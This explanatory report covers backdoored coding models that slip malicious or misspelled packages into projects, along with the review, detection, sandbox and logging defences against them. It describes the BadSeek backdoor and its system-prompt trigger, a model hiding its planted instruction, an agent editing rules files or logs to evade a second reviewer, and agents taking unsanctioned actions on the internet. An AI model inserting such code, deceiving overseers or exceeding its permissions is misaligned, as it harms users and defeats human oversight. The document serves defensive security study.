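A script tag at least shows the address it loads from. A dependency entry usually shows only a package name, and an installer finds and downloads the code. Suppose a developer asks a coding model to show delivery dates on a shop's order page, and the project already uses a package that formats dates. A backdoored model could return this change to `package.json`, the file in which a JavaScript project lists its packages:

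```
 "dependencies": {
-  "placeholder-dates": "^4.2.0"
+  "placeholder-date": "^4.2.0"
 }
```

Both package names are made up. The new name lacks the final "s", and the package belongs to a different author. The model also changes the line of code that loads the package. If the replacement copies the original's functions, the dates appear as requested.

### From a package name to running code

The standard installer for JavaScript is npm, which downloads from a public registry of the same name. Python's public registry is PyPI. For a newly added package, the command `npm install` works through these steps:

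1. It reads the package's name and permitted versions in `package.json`. Here, `^4.2.0` permits version 4.2.0 and any later one below 5.0.0.
2. It asks the registry for a permitted version, normally the newest, and downloads it.
3. It does the same for the packages that this package needs, and for the ones those need.
4. It writes the exact result to a lockfile, which later installations follow.

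None of these steps checks whether this package is the one the project needs or one with a similar name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) notes that anyone with an email address can publish on npm or PyPI, and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

The lockfile entry for the new package might look like this:

```
"node_modules/placeholder-date": {
  "version": "4.2.7",
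  "resolved": "https://registry.npmjs.org/placeholder-date/-/placeholder-date-4.2.7.tgz",
  "integrity": "sha512-[hash of the package file]",
  "hasInstallScript": true
}
```

A lockfile contains each dependency's exact version, its download address and a hash of the file. The installer rejects a file that doesn't match the hash, as a browser does when a script tag includes one. But *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) found wide differences in lockfile content among seven package managers.

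A lockfile protects a project from later changes to a package. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration from January 2026 in which a script named a dependency without fixing its version. The package could be harmless or nonexistent when someone reviewed the script, and the attacker could publish a malicious version afterwards. Fixed versions and lockfiles prevent this with almost no effort. But if a model has already chosen the wrong package, a lockfile doesn't correct the mistake, and the whole team installs that package.

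The last line of the entry shows that the package has an install script, a program that runs during installation, often to compile part of the package. Until version 12 came out in July 2026, npm ran these scripts automatically, with the full permissions of the person installing the package. A developer or agent has to install the package to test the new page, so the attacker's script could run before anyone opened a pull request. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found install scripts in 72% of the 6,420 malicious npm package versions it examined. Earlier research cited in the paper found them in only 2.2% of npm packages.

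### Misspelled names, invented names and hijacked versions

Attackers have long registered misspellings of popular package names and waited for someone to mistype the real name. A backdoored model can itself write the misspelled name into the code.

A coding model can invent a plausible package name that no one has registered. An attacker who notices the suggestion can register the name, and anyone who then follows the model's advice installs the attacker's code. This attack is known as slopsquatting, a term that came from a conversation in April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025). The attack works even if no one has tampered with the model, but it is easier for the owner of a backdoored model, who can train it to write a name they have already registered.

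A hijacked version is a malicious release of a real package, often published through its owner's account. Because the name is correct, anyone who looks it up finds a respectable project. In August 2026, the ChainDrop worm hit more than 400 npm packages with over two billion monthly installs, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*.

The data company Databricks studied about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*, hijacked packages made up 7% of them but more than 99% of the recorded downloads. The download figures are monthly snapshots that probably include many downloads of clean versions, so the number of people who received malicious code may be much lower.

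Hijacked versions are awkward for a backdoored model to use, because its training usually ends before the hijack happens and registries remove malicious versions once someone reports them. The attacker could more easily train the model to request a real package in an old version with a publicly known flaw, since such versions often stay available. A misspelled or invented name gives the attacker more control, because they own the package and can keep it harmless until it is in use.

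### How often honest models invent package names

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples with 16 models. They collected package names from install commands in the output and by asking each model which packages the code or the task required, then checked the names against the registries' lists.

Of the 2.23 million packages that the models recommended, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the 13 open models. The nonexistent packages had 205,474 different names.

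The researchers picked 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and repeated each one ten times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. An attacker can therefore find names that a model will keep suggesting to other people.

Churilov reran the same prompts in April 2026 on five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the names were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. For DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, 4.8% of names were invented, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared in this group.

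Small models are still much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, including small open ones that can run on a developer's computer, and found that they invented about a quarter of their Python package names. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any Churilov tested. His study also left out agents, which can look up a name before using it and so may make fewer of these mistakes.

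### How invented names give an attacker cover

If one model in 1,000 is backdoored, as assumed earlier, finding a wrong package name that honest models also write in 3% of answers raises the probability of a backdoor to only about 3%. Finding the unknown script address raises it to 91%.

Repeating the request doesn't help much in telling sabotage from an honest mistake, because an honest model also tends to repeat the names it invents. Checking whether another model invents the same name can mislead in both directions. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of invented names were each produced by only one of the models they tested, so a name that no other model writes may still be an honest mistake. Churilov found 104 names that all five of his models invented, and an attacker who registered one of those could point out that all five make the same error. More than half of the 104 were one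 character away from a real package name, so a close misspelling isn't proof of intent either.

A malicious substitution is harder to pass off as an honest mistake once the code has been tested. An invented name normally matches no package, so the installation fails and the developer or agent corrects it. A wrong name in a working pull request therefore belongs to a package that exists and does the job. Churilov found that someone had registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months. If 3% of honest answers contain an invented name and 1% of those names now exist, about 3 in 10,000 honest answers would name an existing package by mistake. The probability that a wrong name in working code is a backdoor would then be about 77%.

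That estimate is fragile because Churilov counted a name as invented only if no package had it when the model wrote it, which leaves out lookalikes that were already registered. In tests of small local models, *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the invented names already belonged to lookalike or low-quality packages on PyPI. If honest models led to such packages in 1% of answers, the probability would fall to about 9%.

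Malware in the package doesn't prove that the model was malicious either, because an outsider may have registered a name that an honest model invented. Churilov's models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware, which the registries later removed. An investigator would have much more reason to suspect a package registered shortly before the model's release and recommended only by that model than one registered after several models had been suggesting the name for months.

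### What a reviewer sees

The misspelling is visible in the `package.json` diff, where the old and new names appear one above the other. A reviewer who asks why a request about delivery dates required replacing the date package would probably find the problem. A package added for a new feature is harder to question because the reviewer has no old name to compare it with.

Checking the name against the code isn't always enough, because the name used to install a Python package often differs from the name used to import it. Churilov corrected an earlier version of his study partly because it had counted many correct import names as invented.

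The lockfile is harder to review. One new package can bring in dozens of others, each with an entry like the one above, and GitHub hides changes to npm's lockfile until the reviewer clicks to see them. Reviewers probably don't read these files closely, but the review experiments by Braz and colleagues didn't include a lockfile, so they don't measure how many people skip one.

An agent that edits the project could substitute a dependency by changing only the lockfile. The dependency list in `package.json` would still show the right name, but the lockfile entry would point to a different file and include that file's hash. A simple automatic check can compare each entry's package name with its download address and reject addresses outside the expected registry.

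### Lists of known problems

Many teams run a tool that compares their dependencies with public lists of known vulnerabilities. This works well if a model specifies an old version with a published flaw, but the tool can't flag a new malicious package until someone discovers it.

The time it takes to catch a substituted dependency varies widely. On July 11, 2026, someone published a malicious version of Jscrambler's npm package with an install script that ran a program to steal passwords and other credentials. SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) reported it two days later.

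By contrast, a campaign called MALFEX had been running for more than three years when Arghire (2026) covered it in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* in October 2026. The attackers had published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023, although they may have published some much later than others. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) adds that public advisories did not cover some of the packages.

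A package planted for a backdoored model would probably be more like MALFEX, since a package with few users attracts much less attention than a hijacked version of a popular one.

### Tools that look for malicious packages

Other tools examine the package's own code for signs that it is malicious. Guo and colleagues ran 11 of them on the 6,420 malicious versions and on 7,288 popular packages with no known malware. The table shows results for some of the tools, with false positive rates calculated from the paper's figures.

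| Detector | Method | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known attacks | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| GuardDog | Rules and data-flow analysis | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| GENIE | Strict data-flow rules | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI | A language model judges the code alone | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| Packj (without running the code) | Flags any sensitive operation | 98.7% | 86% |

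IntelGuard and SocketAI used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini. Guo and colleagues rebuilt SocketAI from its published description, so the original may perform better than their version. They attribute most of the gap to IntelGuard's access to descriptions of earlier attacks. SocketAI instead prompted the model to challenge its own suspicions.

The best two detectors did far better than the general scanners did on ordinary flaws, and a team could live with their false alarms. If it adds 200 packages a year, GuardDog's rate implies about five. Two field tests also suggest that the workload is manageable:

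- *MalGuard* (2025) reports a scan of 64,348 PyPI packages, in which the tool flagged 144 and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious.
- *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector that a large company used for 37 days on the 1,596 packages it had adopted. Even on a sensitive setting, it raised only 1.24 false alarms a day.

Neither test could measure recall.

The recall figures in the table probably overstate how often the tools would catch a careful attacker. The test contained only malware that had already been discovered, and 80% of it had no features for avoiding detection. When packages included code that resists analysis, the tools caught about half of them on average. The researchers also used GuardDog to locate suspicious code when deciding which packages were malicious, which may have favored that tool.

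Detection was much weaker for packages that tamper with web pages. IntelGuard found 62.5% of these and GuardDog 27%, because the tools mainly analyze code that runs on servers or developers' machines. A replacement date-handling package that copies passwords from the page could be missed for the same reason. An attacker can also publish a harmless version that passes the scan and add the malicious code in an update, so a team has to scan every new version it installs.

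### Controls that don't depend on recognizing malware

A team can also restrict which packages it installs and what those packages are allowed to do. The table compares three such controls, assuming the attacker registered the misspelled or invented name well in advance.

| Control | Misspelled or invented name | Newly hijacked version |
|---|---|---|
| Install scripts disabled | Stops code during installation only | Stops code during installation only |
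| Waiting period for new releases | Little protection | Good protection if someone finds it quickly |
| List of approved package names | Blocks it | No protection |

GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that npm 12 no longer runs a dependency's install scripts unless the project allows them. By default, npm 12 also blocks packages from web addresses and code repositories outside the registry.

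The drawback is that some legitimate packages don't work until a developer approves their scripts. Few packages have such scripts, so the list of approvals should usually be short. However, GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that npm keeps this list in `package.json`. A coding agent that can edit this file could add the malicious package and approve its script in the same change.

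Malicious code can also run when the program loads the package. *indexed-btree*, an npm package with millions of downloads, hid malicious code in its ordinary code and needed no install script, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026). Databricks found new or changed install scripts in 78% of hijacked versions but only 4% of packages that attackers had created themselves. The 4% figure may miss packages that had a script from their first version, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the 72% that Guo and colleagues found. Even without an install script, a substituted package can run its malicious code when the developer opens the order page.

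A waiting period keeps a project from using a release until it has been public for some days, which gives others time to find malware. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, added this option in July 2025 (*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, 2026), and some package managers offer it too. A one-week wait would have kept out the malicious Jscrambler version. The wait can also delay an urgent security fix, so a team needs a way to make exceptions.

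Waiting does much less against a backdoored model. The attacker can register the package before training starts, so it could be a year old by the time the model recommends `placeholder-date`. A Dependabot setting also wouldn't apply to a package that a coding model adds directly.

An approved list suits the example best because it contains `placeholder-dates` but not `placeholder-date`. The comparison is exact, so a single missing letter stops the installation. The list is also much safer than checking whether a package exists, since an attacker can pass that check by registering any unused name. Some teams enforce the list with a private registry, an internal server that holds copies of approved packages, and set their installers to download only from it.

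A curated list takes the most work of the three controls. Spracklen and colleagues call it a blunt approach that requires constant checking and updating. Someone has to judge each new package and its dependencies, and earlier work cited by Guo and colleagues found that an average npm package relies on 79 others. Developers will press for exceptions if approval takes a week, but someone who approves a package in a minute has probably only looked at its name.

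As with a new script address, the reviewer should look up the package independently, in this case through the original project's website or documentation. Approval should also cover a specific version. In the ChainDrop attack, a list of names alone would have let in every hijacked package that the team already used.

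## How much protection do the checks give together?

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, which describes BadSeek, argues that code review may not prevent harm from a malicious insertion. The code may do its harm when a developer runs it, before any colleague has seen it, and the insertion may not look suspicious.

### Code that runs before review

How much harm the code can do before review depends on what the model inserted. A database injection flaw does no harm on a developer's laptop, because the attacker has to reach the running website to exploit it. A script tag runs as soon as the developer opens the page, but the sign-up form usually holds only made-up test data then. A substituted package is much worse, because it can copy the passwords and access keys stored on the developer's machine, and rejecting the pull request afterwards doesn't get them back.

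A backdoored model can also add a command to a file that runs automatically when someone builds, installs or tests the project. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, lists many such files. It adds that many developers let coding agents run commands without asking for approval, so the harm can occur before the developer has read any of the code.

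Many teams also have a build server that installs the packages and runs the tests when a pull request opens. This usually happens before the reviewer reads the diff, and the server may hold the keys used to release the software.

The developer's first reply is therefore right about packages and build commands. A team can answer it by running new code in an isolated environment, or sandbox, such as a virtual machine or a temporary cloud workspace. For the shop's order page, that could work as follows:

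1. The agent works in a fresh virtual machine that has a copy of the project but none of the developer's passwords or keys.
2. The machine can connect only to a short list of addresses, such as the package registry and the server that runs the model.
3. The agent installs `placeholder-date`, and the package's malicious code runs. It finds no keys to steal, and the machine blocks and records its attempt to contact the attacker's server.
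4. The developer checks the page, sends the diff for review and deletes the machine.

The record from step 3 can expose the insertion, because a package that formats dates has no reason to contact an unknown server. But someone has to read the record, and the attacker can avoid leaving this trace by having the code contact the server only when it runs on the live site. A sandbox run that shows no suspicious connections is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe.

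The build server needs the same isolation. The protection ends if the developer copies the project to an ordinary laptop and runs it there. Malicious code could also send data out through a permitted address, for example by uploading it to a code-hosting site.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that agents can also escape a badly configured sandbox, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The agency recommends using several layers of isolation, blocking all network connections by default, and giving agents credentials that expire as soon as possible.

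One incident supports the advice about networks. In July 2026, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a security challenge. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The agents were working on a hacking task, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary programming, but an agent with no route to the internet couldn't have taken those actions.

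### Insertions that don't look suspicious

For example, people may well miss a single wrong character in a package name, but a check against a list of approved packages would still catch it.

Some insertions are easier for a person to catch than for a scanner. Most scanners would miss BadSeek's administrator rule, but a colleague might know that the company doesn't own the email domain it names. Combining different kinds of checks can therefore catch insertions that one kind alone would miss.

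### What three checks catch

Suppose the developer misses 90% of insertions, the reviewer misses 60% and the scanner misses 90%. These rates are assumptions, since the measured ones vary enormously with the type of flaw. If the three make their errors independently, the share that all of them miss is:

0.90 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.486

The checks together catch 51.4% of insertions, which is better than the 40% that the reviewer catches alone, but nearly half still reach users.

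Independence means that the reviewer is as likely to catch an insertion the developer missed as any other. That is doubtful, since colleagues often overlook similar things. The reviewer also sees only what the developer let through, so the rate that matters is the reviewer's miss rate for those insertions. If it is 80%, the share that all three miss rises to:

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.648

Shared blind spots account for only part of this increase. A reviewer who misses 80% of what the developer missed must miss at least 72% of all insertions (0.90 × 0.80), so this reviewer is also worse overall. If the reviewer still caught 40% of all insertions, including every one the developer caught, the three checks together would miss 54%.

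None of the experiments on developers, reviewers and scanners tested the same insertions on all three, so they can't show how closely the errors are related. An attacker can also choose an insertion that exploits the checks' weaknesses. For example, a scanner with no rule for unknown script addresses misses all of them, which raises the combined miss rate from 48.6% to 54% if the errors are independent.

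### Repeated insertions and narrow triggers

A backdoored model that inserts code often is more likely to be caught at least once. If the checks miss a share m of insertions, and each insertion is a fresh chance to catch one, the probability of at least one catch in n insertions is:

1 − mⁿ

The table applies this to five insertions, using the same assumed rates.

| Result | Independent errors | Reviewer misses 80% of what the developer missed |
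|---|---|---|
| Checks catch at least one of five | 97% | 89% |
| At least one of five reaches users | 96% | 99.5% |
| Average number that reach users | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The team will almost certainly catch at least one malicious insertion and miss at least one other. Catching one protects users from the others only if it leads the team to look for them.

The figures for catching at least one insertion are also too high if the model inserts the same line every time. A reviewer who mistakes the attacker's address for that of a statistics service will probably make the same mistake again, and a scanner without a rule for the address will miss it every time. In the extreme case, where the checks always treat the same line the same way, inserting it five times is no more likely to lead to a catch than inserting it once.

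The attacker can also keep the number of insertions low. BadSeek's developer says it is easy to train a model to insert code only when it receives one specific system prompt, the standing instructions that a product adds to every request. The model would then behave normally outside the targeted product. If the trigger leads to only one insertion, the chance of catching it falls back to 51% or 35%, and the attacker may need only a single script tag on a sign-up page.

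A narrow trigger requires the attacker to predict details of the target's work before training the model. If the target rewrites its system prompt, the backdoor might never activate.

### Removing a line without suspecting the model

A reviewer who finds an unexplained script tag will probably ask the developer to remove it. The developer deletes the line, perhaps assuming the assistant was careless, and merges the rest. This protects the shop's customers from that tag, but the team keeps using the model. The project's history lists the developer as the author of the change, so nothing in it identifies the model's weights as the source.

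This greatly lowers the chance of exposing a backdoor. Suppose one catch in ten leads to an investigation that identifies the model, which is another assumed rate. In the independent case, a single insertion exposes the model about 5% of the time, and five insertions expose it about 23% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.514 × 0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.23

Anyone who suspects BadSeek can easily expose it by asking what its instructions are, because its answer includes the planted one. But its developer thinks an attacker could easily train a model to give an innocent answer instead.

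A team tracing an insertion first needs to know which model wrote the code. OWASP recommends recording who approved each AI-written change and which tool and model version produced it. A change often mixes the model's code with the developer's, so the editor or agent would ideally record the source of each line. For an open-weight model, the record should include a checksum of the weights, because companies rename and adapt these models.

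The same records help after a model comes under suspicion. Kernel developers could recheck the University of Minnesota's earlier changes because they knew who had submitted them. A team that doesn't know which changes came from a suspect model would have to recheck everything.

A backdoored agent with access to the evidence could try to alter it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with five other agencies, recommends that agents not be allowed to write to logs. The NCSC advises keeping transcripts of agents' sessions alongside network records and, where possible, making logs impossible to change.

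A full transcript also lets the team replay the session. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that agents can act differently on identical prompts, so one harmless result doesn't clear the model. If a backdoor acts in 30% of the attempts that meet its trigger, one rerun misses it 70% of the time, while ten independent reruns all miss it about 3% of the time. A team that runs an open-weight model can keep the exact weights for these reruns, but the provider of a hosted model may have replaced the version that wrote the code.

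Companies could detect a backdoor that acts only once at each of them by sharing reports. If the backdoor inserts the same script address at 100 companies and the checks are independent, about 51 would catch it, but each would see only one odd line. Dozens of reports linking that address to the same model would be very strong evidence of a backdoor.

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends monitoring databases of AI incidents and telling a model's users how to report security problems. But if the model's publisher planted the backdoor, reports sent only to the publisher would achieve nothing, so they would also need to go to a national security agency or an independent database.

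### Which changes are worth making

The next table shows how three improvements would change the 48.6% miss rate. Their effects are assumed too, and the calculation again treats errors as independent.

| Change | Assumed effect | Missed by all checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 48.6% |
| Security-focused review | Reviewer misses 40% instead of 60% | 32.4% |
| Second model from another source | Catches half of what the other checks miss | 24.3% |
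| Alert for new addresses and packages | Scanner misses 10% instead of 90% | 5.4% |

The alert has by far the largest effect, but it only helps against insertions that name something outside the project. It does not catch a missing permission check, so the team still depends on the other two improvements for that.

Reviewers can't give every change a security-focused review, so it is most practical to reserve it for sensitive files. OWASP recommends requiring named reviewers for files such as build settings and deployment scripts. A team worried about BadSeek's script tag should also require them for its dependency lists and the templates for its sign-up and payment pages.

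OWASP's list of sensitive files also includes rules files, which contain instructions that coding assistants read in every session. An agent can edit these files, so a backdoored model could add an instruction for other assistants to ignore a certain web address. A clean second model that followed this instruction during review would approve the malicious code, even though it shares no weights with the first. A person should therefore approve every edit to a rules file.

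Smaller changes aren't in the table because the experiments don't support even a rough estimate of their effect. They should still make unrelated edits easier to notice. OWASP reports, without giving figures, that agents routinely change files unrelated to the request and that overlooking these edits is the most common review failure with coding agents. A team can limit an agent to certain folders or automatically flag edits outside them. Neither measure would catch a script tag added to the page that the developer asked the agent to edit.

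Isolation isn't in the table either, because it doesn't reduce the number of insertions that reach users. But it limits the damage malicious code can do before review, even if nobody recognizes the code as malicious. For a team whose agents install packages, isolation is probably the first change to make, followed by the alert.

### What official guidance rests on

Government agencies recommend many of these measures, but mostly because of general security principles rather than experiments on AI-written code. NIST's 2024 document is about how organizations develop AI models, and its section on code review covers the code that makes up a model, not the code a model writes. It recommends scanning all models for backdoors, which is hard to do without a reliable scanner. It also recommends deciding in advance when to stop using a model and being ready to work without it. It cites other frameworks,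 a list of common risks and a classification of attacks.

NIST has also been revising its general framework for secure software development, and published a draft, *SSDF Version 1.2*, in December 2025. The two new practices listed in NIST's summary of the changes concern improving security processes over time and delivering reliable updates, not reviewing AI-written code.

Joint guidance from government security agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026) recommends overlapping layers of defense and using AI agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Taken literally, that would rule out using an agent on a sign-up page that handles customers' passwords. The guidance illustrates the main risks with hypothetical scenarios, such as an attacker misusing an agent that approves purchases.

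The NCSC's advice responds to several incidents in which AI agents took unauthorized actions. These incidents are better evidence for isolating agents than for any particular way of reviewing their code. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the advice to August 20 and says formal guidance will eventually replace it. The agency expects good practice to change as the evidence develops.

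The NCSC's earlier advice deals more directly with AI-written code. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* summarizes a March 2026 post by Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the agency. Chismon recommends asking for proof of where a model came from, having AI review all code, and setting fixed limits on what code can do even if an attacker controls it. A browser policy that blocks scripts from unapproved addresses is one such limit. OWASP accepts AI review only in addition to human review, and warns that tests written by the same agent as the code provide no independent assurance. OWASP supports its recommendations by describing possible attacks, but doesn't measure how well the recommendations work.

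The most recent of these documents, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (October 2026), advises more review, testing and approval for riskier code, so a login system gets more than an internal prototype. This is sensible for honest mistakes, which do more damage in a login system. But a backdoored model can insert malicious code in a change that looks minor, such as a new phone number field, and a substituted package in a prototype can still steal the keys on a developer's machine.
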